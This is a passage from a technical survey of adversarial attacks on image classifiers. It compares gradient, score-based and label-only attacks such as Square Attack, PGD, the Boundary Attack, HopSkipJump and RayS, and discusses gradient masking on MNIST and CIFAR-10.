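Square Attack finds a smaller share of the vulnerable images than it does on MNIST, and the gradient attacks find a larger share. These two differences may have different causes.

Input dimension could explain the first part, since gradient-free searches generally need more queries as the number of input values grows. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 5,000 queries on every dataset, which is several queries per input value on MNIST and one for every 30 on ImageNet.

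They also kept the same schedule for square sizes. Over the last 1,000 queries, each square covers about 1.25% of the image. The next table gives the side length of that square in the $\ell_\infty$ attack and the number of possible moves, counting every position and every choice of sign for each colour channel. The ImageNet row assumes the usual 224 by 224 pixel input.

| Dataset | Input values | Queries per input value | Side of the last squares | Possible moves at that size | Square Attack's share of broken images |
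|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (challenge network) | 784 | 6.4 | 3 | 1,352 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (three networks) | 3,072 | 1.6 | 4 | 6,728 | 76–80% |
| ImageNet (Engstrom) | 150,528 | 0.03 | 25 | 320,000 | 46% |

With 1,000 draws, the attack can sample about half of the possible moves on MNIST but at most 15% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet. On ImageNet its squares are also never smaller than 25 pixels across, so it can produce finer detail only by overlapping them.

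Square Attack's share falls as the dimension rises, as this explanation predicts, but three datasets are weak evidence. The networks also differ in design, and $\epsilon$ falls from 0.3 on MNIST to 4/255 on ImageNet. A high dimension alone doesn't defeat the attack, which quickly broke an undefended ImageNet network, although at a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.05. The attack seems to be less effective when a high dimension is combined with adversarial training, which leaves fewer perturbations that work.

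The choice of norm also matters. Square Attack's share on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm is 46%, the same as on ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. An $\ell_2$ threat set has no corners, so the attacker has to divide a fixed total among the pixels and cannot move every pixel to its limit, which makes the search harder. This is consistent with Tashiro and colleagues' results on an undefended ImageNet network, where Square Attack needed more than ten times as many queries in the $\ell_2$ norm as in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

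On these networks, a few gradient steps lower accuracy more than thousands of Square Attack queries do. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) ran ten steps of plain PGD with cross-entropy on the TRADES CIFAR-10 network. This left 56.7% accuracy, compared with 59.43% after 5,000 queries of Square Attack. Estimating ten gradients one input value at a time would take 30,730 queries, about six times as many as Square Attack used. A researcher testing a network could easily run that many, so the standard 5,000-query run is a rather undemanding test on photographs.

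### Why the gradient attacks do better

Something about training at $\epsilon=0.3$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm seems to make MNIST so hard for PGD. Input dimension does not explain the difficulty, because PGD did as well as the linear-region attack on the MNIST network trained in the Euclidean norm, which has the same 784 inputs.

The threshold filters are a plausible cause. They suit MNIST, because a threshold in the middle of the range preserves the shape of a digit drawn almost entirely in black and white. Pixels in a photograph take values across the whole range, so reducing them to "on" or "off" would discard much of the picture. Training is therefore less likely to produce such filters.

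Even if a CIFAR-10 network had threshold filters, they would give PGD a wrong gradient less often. With $\epsilon=8/255$, a filter that outputs zero for a given pixel can become active only if the pixel is within 0.031 of the threshold. For most other pixels below the threshold, the zero gradient is correct, because no allowed change affects the filter's output. This reasoning is indirect. A better test would be to train MNIST networks that can't form threshold filters and see whether Square Attack still beats PGD on them.

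A related explanation is that the loss is smoother on CIFAR-10. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image along two perpendicular directions, one of which was the sign of the gradient. The surface was smooth for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and very uneven for one trained on single-step FGSM images. For MNIST, they cite an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks have complex loss surfaces, and they changed their attack's settings to handle this. A plot of two directions out of 3,072 could easily miss a rough region, so the plots are weak evidence on their own.

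Random restarts provide a better check, because new starting points should break many more images if PGD often gets stuck. On the TRADES CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 55.61% after one 100-step run with cross-entropy and 55.27% after five, so the restarts added 34 images to the 2,931 already broken. On the MNIST challenge network, 50 restarts increased the number of broken images by almost half. The two tests used different numbers of restarts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the starting point matters much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

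Choosing which wrong class to aim for does help on photographs. In Croce and Hein's comparison, targeted Auto-PGD beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, by 4.3 points on Engstrom's ImageNet network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Part of this gain comes from a larger budget, because the targeted version ran once for each of nine classes and the untargeted version had five restarts. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better. So the untargeted attack probably fails on some photographs because, of the possible wrong classes, it climbs towards an unsuitable one. A white-box attacker can correct this and still use gradients.

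Smoothness may help the gradient attacks without much affecting Square Attack. Qin's group trained a CIFAR-10 network to have a locally linear loss. Square Attack broke 79% of the images that the ensemble broke on that network, the same share as on Madry's network. If extra smoothness hampered Square Attack's random search, the share should have been lower.

### Later attacks and later networks

Later attacks lowered some of these scores slightly, and they did so with gradients. Sriramanan and colleagues' attack maximises

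$$\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x')-p_y(x')+\lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The first part is the margin loss, computed from probabilities instead of logits. The second part rewards any large change in the probabilities, which early in the run pushes the search towards classes that have already gained ground. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, so that the attack finishes on the margin alone. Like Square Attack, it starts from a corner of the threat set.

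One 100-step run of this attack left the TRADES CIFAR-10 network with 53.29% accuracy, compared with 55.61% for PGD on cross-entropy and 54.19% for PGD on the ordinary margin loss. A targeted version with 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 53.01%, leaving seven fewer images correctly classified than the full AutoAttack ensemble did. On the TRADES MNIST network, 1,000 restarts of the attack left 92.57% accuracy, compared with 92.97% for one run of Square Attack.

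Gains this small are typical for networks that many researchers have attacked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), note that the top three attacks on the public leaderboard for Madry's CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.07 points. They warn that new attacks may be overfitting to a couple of familiar networks, and offer a larger collection of networks to test on.

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is an ensemble that runs its attacks one after another, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break, with Square Attack last. Any image that Square Attack breaks is therefore one that all the gradient attacks missed. If Square Attack breaks more than 0.2% of the test images at this stage, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable and the leaderboard flags the entry.

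In 2021 the leaderboard had 101 entries for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and only one carried the flag. If the check covered every entry, Square Attack broke at most 20 additional images out of 10,000 on each unflagged CIFAR network. For Madry's CIFAR-10 network, this would tighten the earlier limit of 24 images, although that limit compares Square Attack with targeted Auto-PGD alone. However, the leaderboard's rules exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, which are among the designs most likely to mislead a gradient attack.

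*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, by Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), tests indirectly whether an ensemble needs Square Attack. Their method chooses from 11 attacks, all of which use gradients. At each stage it adds the attack and step count that break the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for each of two norms on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 1,000 steps, and ran both unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench networks.

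These gradient-only ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and a rival ensemble on 44 of the 45 networks. On the remaining network, the rival ensemble broke two more images. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the gradient-only ensembles reduced accuracy by 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, a difference of one to nine images. The top network's accuracy was 66.53% under the gradient-only ensemble and 66.58% under AutoAttack.

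Dropping Square Attack therefore did not reduce the total number of images broken, although it may still break a few that the gradient-only ensembles miss. Liu and colleagues took their networks from the January 2022 leaderboard. The models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues had collected by 2021 were all variants of ResNet and WideResNet, two families of convolutional network. Square Attack might contribute more or less on other kinds of network, since the argument for using squares depends on convolutional filters.

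## Tests in a norm the network was not trained for

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (an $\ell_\infty$ bound). They also attacked it with PGD in the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm and reported "quite good accuracy" for changes of length up to 4.5. Later gradient-free attacks fooled the network on nearly every image with changes little more than half that length, so PGD had greatly overstated its Euclidean robustness.

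### What training in one norm covers

The $\ell_\infty$ threat set is a box around the image, and the $\ell_2$ threat set is a ball. For a 784-pixel image, a box with $\epsilon=0.3$ contains every change of Euclidean length up to 0.3, and its corners lie $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$ from the centre. This box overlaps a ball of radius 2.5, but neither contains the other. An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 2.5 can change every pixel by 0.089, which stays well inside the box, or turn six black pixels white, which is far outside it.

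PGD training lowers the loss only at points inside the $\ell_\infty$ box. A network that fails when six pixels change completely may still be as robust inside the box as claimed. A poor Euclidean result therefore counts against the separate claim about changes of Euclidean length 4.5, but it does not refute the $\ell_\infty$ claim.

The test is still worth running because Mądry and colleagues meant the box to capture images that look alike to a person, and they called for broader measures of similarity. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the contest's limit of 0.3 and attacked the same MNIST defence using changes with a small $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Some pixels changed a lot, but the images showed little visible distortion.

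The Euclidean length of the change has to stay small enough for the digit to remain readable. Mądry and colleagues noted that some of their adversarial images with changes of length up to 4 would mislead people too, so shorter changes give a clearer test.

### A gap of more than 30 points

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network with perturbations of three $\ell_2$ lengths. They gave each black-box attack 10,000 queries per image and ran Square Attack only once. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

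| Attack | Uses the network's gradients | Length 2.0 | Length 2.5 | Length 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | yes | 79.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| PGD, 10 starts | yes | 67.4 | 51.3 | 29.8 |
| PGD, 100 starts | yes | 59.8 | 36.0 | 12.7 |
| SignHunter | no | 95.9 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| SimBA | no | 87.6 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Bandits | no | 80.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Square Attack | no | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

At perturbation length 2.5, the network appears fairly robust to a single run of PGD but has almost no robustness to Square Attack. If the network classifies about 98.5% of unaltered images correctly, the PGD run found less than a third of the vulnerable images. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a single run found 57% of the images known to be vulnerable.

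Restarts help PGD a great deal but don't close the gap. At length 2.0, PGD still left more than half of the images correctly classified when Croce, Rauber and Hein ran it with 10,000 restarts. Their linear-region attack left only 3.2%, which suggests that Square Attack's 16.7% is also too high, by more than ten points. These comparisons are approximate because the two groups may have used different images and PGD settings.

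Square Attack needs a different kind of move in the Euclidean norm, because changing one pixel more leaves less of the budget for the others. It picks two square windows at random, erases the existing change in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign in the other. Every candidate change has the full allowed Euclidean length before pixel values are clipped to the legal range. Repeated moves can concentrate the budget in a small part of the image, so individual pixels can change by much more than 0.3.

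### Why other black-box attacks failed

SignHunter did worse than a single run of PGD at every length. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that its Euclidean version searches only the corners of a small box inside the ball, where every pixel changes by the same amount. For length 2.5 that amount is 0.089, less than a third of the per-pixel change used in training, so SignHunter never left the threat set that the network was trained for. Its result of 94.9% is therefore unsurprising and is not evidence of robustness in the rest of the ball.

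SimBA makes large changes to individual pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned it and settled on steps of 0.5, applied to one pixel at a time in random order. A budget of 2.5 allows 25 such steps. However, SimBA can't undo a step that later proves to be a poor use of the budget, and it misses pixel changes that help only in combination. These limits may explain why it did worse than one run of PGD even after tuning.

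Bandits did about as well as a single PGD run at length 2.0 and beat PGD with 100 starts at 2.5, although it estimates gradients and so might be expected to fail wherever PGD does. Its estimates use changes of finite size, which may reach past some flat regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tuned three of its settings for this network. Someone who tried only SignHunter and SimBA would have concluded that gradient-free attacks confirmed the PGD result.

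### Label-only attacks on the same network

Two years earlier, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had found the same weakness with attacks that use only the network's predicted labels. They attacked both an undefended convolutional network and the trained network that Mądry's group had released. For each image they recorded the length of the shortest adversarial change that an attack found, counting a failed attack as infinite and an already misclassified image as zero. The median is the length at which accuracy falls to 50%. They also reported accuracy at a fixed length of 1.5.

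| Attack | What it uses | Undefended: median length | Undefended: accuracy at 1.5 | PGD-trained: median length | PGD-trained: accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradients | 1.1 | 13% | 4.8 | 88% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | scores | 1.1 | 37% | 3.4 | 88% |
| Transfer | other networks' gradients | 1.1 | 14% | 3.7 | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | labels | 3.4 | 91% | 1.9 | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 1.2 | 21% | 1.4 | 37% |
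| Best of all attacks on each image | | 1.1 | 8% | 1.4 | 35% |

The Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced the median perturbation length on the PGD-trained network from 4.8 to 1.4. Turning two black pixels white is a change of about 1.4. With perturbations limited to a length of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 51 percentage points lower under the Boundary Attack than under PGD.

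On the undefended network, which serves as a control, PGD did slightly better than the Boundary Attack, so the Boundary Attack isn't simply the stronger method. It did better than PGD only on the PGD-trained network, as one would expect if that network's gradients were misleading. Replacing the true gradients with estimates from the scores did not help, since accuracy stayed at 88%. Schott and colleagues made these estimates by measuring the slope for each pixel separately, repeated the attack with different step sizes, and found that NES did no better.

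The Pointwise Attack's success is more surprising, because the attack isn't designed to keep changes small in Euclidean distance. It turns random pixels black or white until the label changes, then resets as many of them as it can. It beat PGD on the adversarially trained network, despite being far weaker than PGD on the undefended one.

Schott and colleagues found adversarial examples that changed a median of 4 pixels against the PGD-trained network and 9 against the undefended one. By that measure, $\ell_\infty$ training had made the network more fragile. They also wrote that the PGD-trained network's adversarial changes are as small in Euclidean length as those of undefended networks. Their figures support a slightly weaker statement, because the PGD-trained network kept 35% accuracy at length 1.5, compared with 8% for the undefended one.

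### Why the gradients mislead in one norm and not the other

A network's gradient at a given image doesn't depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make, but whether it is a good guide does. Inside the box, a black pixel can't reach a filter threshold of 0.5, so the filter's zero gradient is correct. Inside a Euclidean ball of radius 2.5, the attacker can turn the pixel white, which may affect the network's output even though the filter's gradient at the original image is zero.

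Random starts are also less useful in the ball. A start drawn uniformly from it changes each pixel by only about 0.09, because the budget is spread over all 784 pixels. Such a start has about a one in 100 million chance of lifting a given black pixel above 0.5. PGD can still make progress through pixels already near a threshold, which may be why restarts lowered accuracy as much as they did.

Schott and colleagues' results for another network support this explanation. This was an ordinary convolutional network, without adversarial training, that rounded every input pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Its median adversarial change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm was 0.34, the same as for the PGD-trained network. In the Euclidean norm it was 0.9, below the undefended network's 1.1. Thresholding makes small changes to many pixels useless, but an attacker can still push nine pixels across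 the threshold with a change of Euclidean length 1.5.

On this rounded network, the Boundary Attack left 84% accuracy at perturbation length 1.5, while PGD left 11% once Schott and colleagues gave it a substitute gradient for the rounding step. A tester who used only the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

Masking is therefore best reported for a particular attack and threat set. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's obscurity to PGD with 100 starts is at least 33.6 points in the Euclidean ball of radius 2.5. In the box it was trained for, its obscurity to PGD with 50 restarts is at least 1.6 points, based on the contest results. Both true values may be higher, but the one for the ball can be higher by at most 2.4 points, because no more robust accuracy than that remains.

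### Training against several norms at once

One remedy is to include Euclidean attacks in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried this with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST. They ran all the attacks on each training image, then trained either on every resulting image or only on the one with the highest loss. They found ordinary PGD inefficient in the $\ell_1$ norm, so they designed a stronger attack that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

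The resulting network resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but gradient attacks in the other two norms made it look more robust than it was. Gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that networks trained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm learn features that mask gradients for other norms, and that training on strong gradient attacks does not prevent this.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same problem in MNIST networks trained with these two strategies. The networks held up reasonably well against gradient attacks, but their gradients were masked. The network trained on images from every attack was weak against label-only attacks in the $\ell_1$ norm.

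Some loss of robustness may be unavoidable even when the gradients are sound. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple two-class task with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small and shrinks as $d$ grows. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\epsilon=2\eta$ can shift all $d$ of these features to the other class's mean, while an $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip $x_0$.

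Inputs from class $+1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack have the same distribution as inputs from class $-1$ under the $\ell_1$ attack. A classifier cannot tell these two groups apart, so its error rates on them add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged. Averaged over the two attacks, the error is therefore at least one half, no better than always guessing the same class.

The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms but not to the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual, so it doesn't show that the MNIST network had to be weak in that norm. It also concerns true robustness, which doesn't depend on how well an attack performs. On MNIST, the network seems to lose robustness in one norm while its gradients hide that loss.

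### Whether CIFAR-10 networks behave the same way

There is much less evidence for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues plotted the Euclidean robustness of their $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network, but only under PGD, which gave misleading results on MNIST. The Euclidean comparisons described above, by Schott and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and colleagues, are for MNIST. Square Attack added nothing to the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 networks in the Euclidean norm, but those networks were trained for that norm.

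Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together. This usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each attack alone, but they single out MNIST as the case where masking worsened the results. They also tested attacks that combine a scaled-down change from each norm. They proved that, for a linear classifier, these attacks are no stronger than choosing the better norm for each image, and they found the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 networks.

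This suggests that the networks are close to linear within these threat sets, in which case gradients should guide attacks well. But if the evidence comes only from gradient attacks, gradient masking could produce the same agreement by weakening the separate and mixed attacks alike.

The threshold explanation also predicts less masking on CIFAR-10, where such filters are less likely to form. A direct test would run PGD, Square Attack and the Boundary Attack in the Euclidean norm on an $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network. If either gradient-free attack clearly outperformed PGD, that would show that the problem extends beyond MNIST. If Square Attack did worse than PGD, that would be only weak evidence that the problem doesn't extend to CIFAR-10, because Square Attack found fewer than half of the known vulnerable images on a Euclidean-trained CIFAR-10 network where gradient-based attacks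 worked well.

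## Attacks that see only the predicted label

In Schott and colleagues' tests on MNIST, which measured changes by Euclidean distance, the Boundary Attack used only predicted labels but broke a network that had withstood PGD. Almost every small change to an image leaves its predicted label the same, so label-only attacks start with a large change that already makes the network misclassify the image, then shrink that change while keeping the misclassification.

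### Shrinking a change that already works

Let $\phi(x')$ be 1 if the network misclassifies $x'$ and −1 if it doesn't. One query gives the attacker this value, and the attack tries to solve

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(x')=1 .$$

PGD instead fixes the size of the change and raises the loss. To compare the two, researchers count a label-only attack as successful if the smallest change it finds is at most $\epsilon$.

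The earlier one-dimensional example shows the advantage of starting outside the limit. Its loss is flat for changes of up to 0.2, and the network misclassifies the input beyond 0.25. With a limit of 0.3, PGD usually starts on the flat part and never moves. If the same formula holds for larger changes, a label-only attacker can start at 0.9, where the prediction is wrong, and repeatedly halve the interval between a right and a wrong prediction. It queries 0.45 (wrong), 0.225 (right), 0.3375 (wrong) and 0.281 (wrong), so it finds an adversarial change below 0.3 in four queries.

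Masking in the loss doesn't affect this search, because the decision boundary is the set of points where the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class have equal scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 can remove the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but it doesn't move the boundary.

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the outputs of a first. During training, the network divides its scores by a constant called the temperature. It drops the division at test time, so the scores become much larger and the probabilities round to 1 and 0. FGSM failed completely on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The Boundary Attack's median change, converted to Euclidean length, was 1.8 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.7 on an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.20 on the distilled network and 0.13 on the ordinary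 one, which is somewhat worse for the attack but still a very small change.

Label-only attacks need consistent labels near the decision boundary, but a network with random components may return different labels for the same image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found randomised defences quite resistant to label-only attacks for this reason, and *Closing the Gap* (2023) makes the same point about defences that randomise the input. A jagged boundary can also hinder these attacks. This may be why PGD with a substitute gradient far outperformed the Boundary Attack on the MNIST network that rounded its input pixels.

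### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack is a random walk along the decision boundary. It estimates no gradient.

1. Draw images of random pixels until the network misclassifies one.
2. Add random noise to the current image, then rescale the change so that the distance to the original stays the same. This is a sideways move on a sphere around the original.
3. Query the network. If the prediction is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again.
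4. Keep the new image if the prediction is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat until the inward steps have shrunk to almost nothing.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways move, about half of these moves should leave the input misclassified. The attack shortens the moves if far fewer than half do, and lengthens them if half or more do.

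With enough queries, the Boundary Attack comes close to matching white-box attacks on undefended networks. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, its median change was about 15% longer than that of DeepFool, a gradient attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and jumps to the nearest estimated boundary. But the Boundary Attack evaluated the network 1.2 million times per image on average, while DeepFool needed 7 evaluations and 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack's result can also depend on its random path, since ten runs on one image ended at two different places, at similar distances from the original.

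Brendel and colleagues did not test the Boundary Attack on a PGD-trained network. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) tried it on one for MNIST in *HopSkipJumpAttack* and found that it did not work in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Its good results against PGD training therefore come from the Euclidean norm, for which Brendel and colleagues designed it.

### HopSkipJump and gradients from labels

The Boundary Attack learns little from a sideways move that fails. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, uses both successes and failures to estimate which way the boundary faces. At the boundary, the margin between the best wrong class and the correct class is zero, so the label at a nearby point shows whether the margin has risen or fallen. The attack queries $B$ points in random directions $u_b$, each at a small distance $\delta$, and computes

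$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x'+\delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

The attack gives positive weight to directions that lead to a wrong label and negative weight to the others. It also subtracts the average weight from each one, which reduces the noise when most points fall on one side of the decision boundary.

The full attack alternates between the boundary and the region beyond it.

1. Blend the original image with random noise until the network misclassifies it.
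2. Use binary search between this image and the original to find a point just beyond the boundary.
3. Estimate the gradient direction there from labels.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the network misclassifies the new point.
5. Return to the binary search.

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack moves by the sign of the estimate, as PGD does. Its binary search lowers a common limit on all pixel changes and clips any change that exceeds it.

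Labels at the boundary are surprisingly informative about the gradient. If the boundary is flat, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{2B/(2B+\pi d)}$ for $B$ directions and $d$ input values. HopSkipJump starts with 100 directions, which gives a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10. SPSA gets about 0.13 from 100 score queries, because it needs two per direction. HopSkipJump also uses some queries to reach the boundary, and it increases the number of directions in proportion to the square root of the round number.

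HopSkipJump follows gradients at the decision boundary, whereas PGD starts near the original image, so a flat loss around the original doesn't stop HopSkipJump. A rough boundary might stop it, because its probes are very short. Chen and colleagues set the probe length $\delta$ to the current distance divided by the input dimension $d$, which is about 0.0004 for an MNIST change of size 0.3. Their convergence proof is for the Euclidean norm and assumes exact gradients and a smooth margin. It guarantees only a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, which may not be the nearest boundary point.

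### RayS and its search over signs

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed a label-only attack for the $\ell_\infty$ norm that estimates no gradient. It considers only directions $s$ in which every input value moves by the same amount, up or down. Along each such ray, it looks for

$$g(s)=\min\{r>0:\phi(x+rs)=1\},\qquad s\in\{-1,+1\}^d,$$

which is the smallest change per pixel that makes the network wrong. The search for a good $s$ resembles SignHunter, except that it compares distances to the boundary instead of losses.

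1. Start with every sign positive.
2. Flip the signs of one block of the image, beginning with the whole image, then halves, quarters and smaller blocks.
3. Query the flipped direction at the best radius found so far. If the prediction is correct, discard the flip.
4. If the prediction is wrong, use binary search to find a smaller radius, and keep the flip if the radius improves.

The single query in the third step avoids many binary searches, since most flips don't help. The query is reliable only if a correct prediction at the current radius means that every prediction closer in along the ray is also correct. A ray could pass through a thin adversarial region and come out again, in which case RayS would discard a useful direction.

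Given enough queries, the version of RayS that flips one sign at a time stops when no single flip reduces the distance further. Like SignHunter, it can miss improvements that require flipping several signs at once. RayS has no settings except the query limit, so a researcher can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size.

RayS does not estimate the gradient, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that RayS's block flips gradually recover the gradient's signs at the boundary, and that its performance approaches FGSM's. By their formula, with its unknown constant set to 1, random guessing would need about 15 trillion sign vectors for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

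### Results against PGD training

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against a public MNIST network trained by Mądry's method, at the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.3. With 50,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 11.0% of the images, compared with 7.4% for the basic iterative method, a white-box attack that is essentially PGD without random starts.

The contest results provide a stronger comparison. Of the images that the challenge network classified correctly, PGD with 50 restarts broke 9.0% and Guided Local Attack broke 10.7%. HopSkipJump's success rate of 11.0% corresponds to a robust accuracy of 87.58%, slightly below the lowest score on the leaderboard. That lead is too small to show that HopSkipJump is the strongest attack. If Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, as in their other MNIST tests, the success rate has a standard error of about one point. They may also have used a different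 network from the one in the contest. Still, HopSkipJump seems to have matched the best white-box attacks using only predicted labels.

On CIFAR-10, label-only attacks were weaker than PGD. Chen and Gu ran several attacks on 1,000 test images with $\epsilon=0.031$ and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Both PGD columns show results for 100-step attacks.

| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SignHunter | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS |
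|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

RayS left 3.4 points more accuracy than PGD on the network trained by Mądry's method, and 2.0 points more on the one trained with TRADES. The first network is probably not the one that Mądry and colleagues released, because twenty steps of PGD left it with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 45.8% in their own test. That difference is large for a sample of 1,000 images.

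Two label-only attacks can differ more in strength from each other than one of them does from PGD. On the network trained by Mądry's method, PGD reduced accuracy by 36.8 points and RayS by 33.4, but HopSkipJump reduced it by only 10.6. Yet on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.7% of images within 10,000 queries, almost the same as RayS. Success on an undefended network is therefore a poor test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a PGD-trained one.

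More queries would probably not have helped RayS much, since its results settled after about 10,000. PGD could still break more images, so a flat curve of accuracy against queries doesn't prove that the remaining images are robust.

### The defences that RayS exposed

RayS gave very different results on the last three networks in the table. All three were trained with methods that generate adversarial images differently from standard PGD training. Sensible adversarial training stops each attack once it has fooled the network, feature scattering generates the images without using their labels, and adversarial interpolation alters the labels as well as the images.

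RayS lowered accuracy by 15.4 points more than the stronger of the two PGD attacks on sensible adversarial training, 10.3 more on feature scattering and 22.0 more on adversarial interpolation. Under both PGD attacks, all three had seemed at least as robust as the network trained by Mądry's method, but under RayS they were clearly less robust than both that network and TRADES.

Square Attack would not have revealed this. Its results are within 0.5 points of PGD with the margin loss on all three networks. SignHunter's results are closer to those of PGD with cross-entropy, which it also uses as its loss. A researcher who ran PGD and Square Attack on the same loss would have gotten similar results from two very different searches, and might have taken this as evidence that the gradients were sound.

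Chen and Gu suggest that the losses were misleading. Cross-entropy can be higher for a correctly classified image than for an adversarial one, as in the earlier three-class example, and they say the margin loss can also mislead an attack. Square Attack, which uses the margin to guide its search, can miss an adversarial image if the route to it passes through images with a higher margin. RayS uses no scores and compares only distances to points that the network misclassifies.

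The scores were a misleading guide for attacks on these networks with or without gradients, so the problem isn't limited to gradients. But Chen and Gu's white-box tests were fairly weak. They report no random restarts or targeted losses, both of which can make PGD considerably stronger. RayS shows that PGD overstated robustness on these networks, but not that every gradient attack would have.

### Distance and success at a fixed size

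RayS looks for the smallest change, so Chen and Gu could also report the average distance to the boundary over all test images. It was 0.038 for the network trained by Mądry's method, 0.040 for the one trained with TRADES, and between 0.029 and 0.031 for the other three.

The average boundary distance can't replace robust accuracy. If three images have distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09, the average is 0.04, which is above the limit of 0.031, but an attacker can still fool the network on two of them. If all three distances are 0.032, the average is lower but every image is safe. The median has a similar problem, since it gives only the $\epsilon$ at which robust accuracy is about 50%. The full list of distances gives the robust accuracy at every $\epsilon$.

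The distances also depend on how good the attack is. On the network trained by Mądry's method, the average distance was 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.038 with RayS. The true average cannot be higher than 0.038.

### Whether adversarial training helps less against label-only attacks

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that adversarial training protects a network less well against label-only attacks than against white-box ones. They measure this with the robustness gain,

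$$\eta=\frac{\text{length of the change needed on the trained network}}{\text{length of the change needed on an ordinary network}},$$

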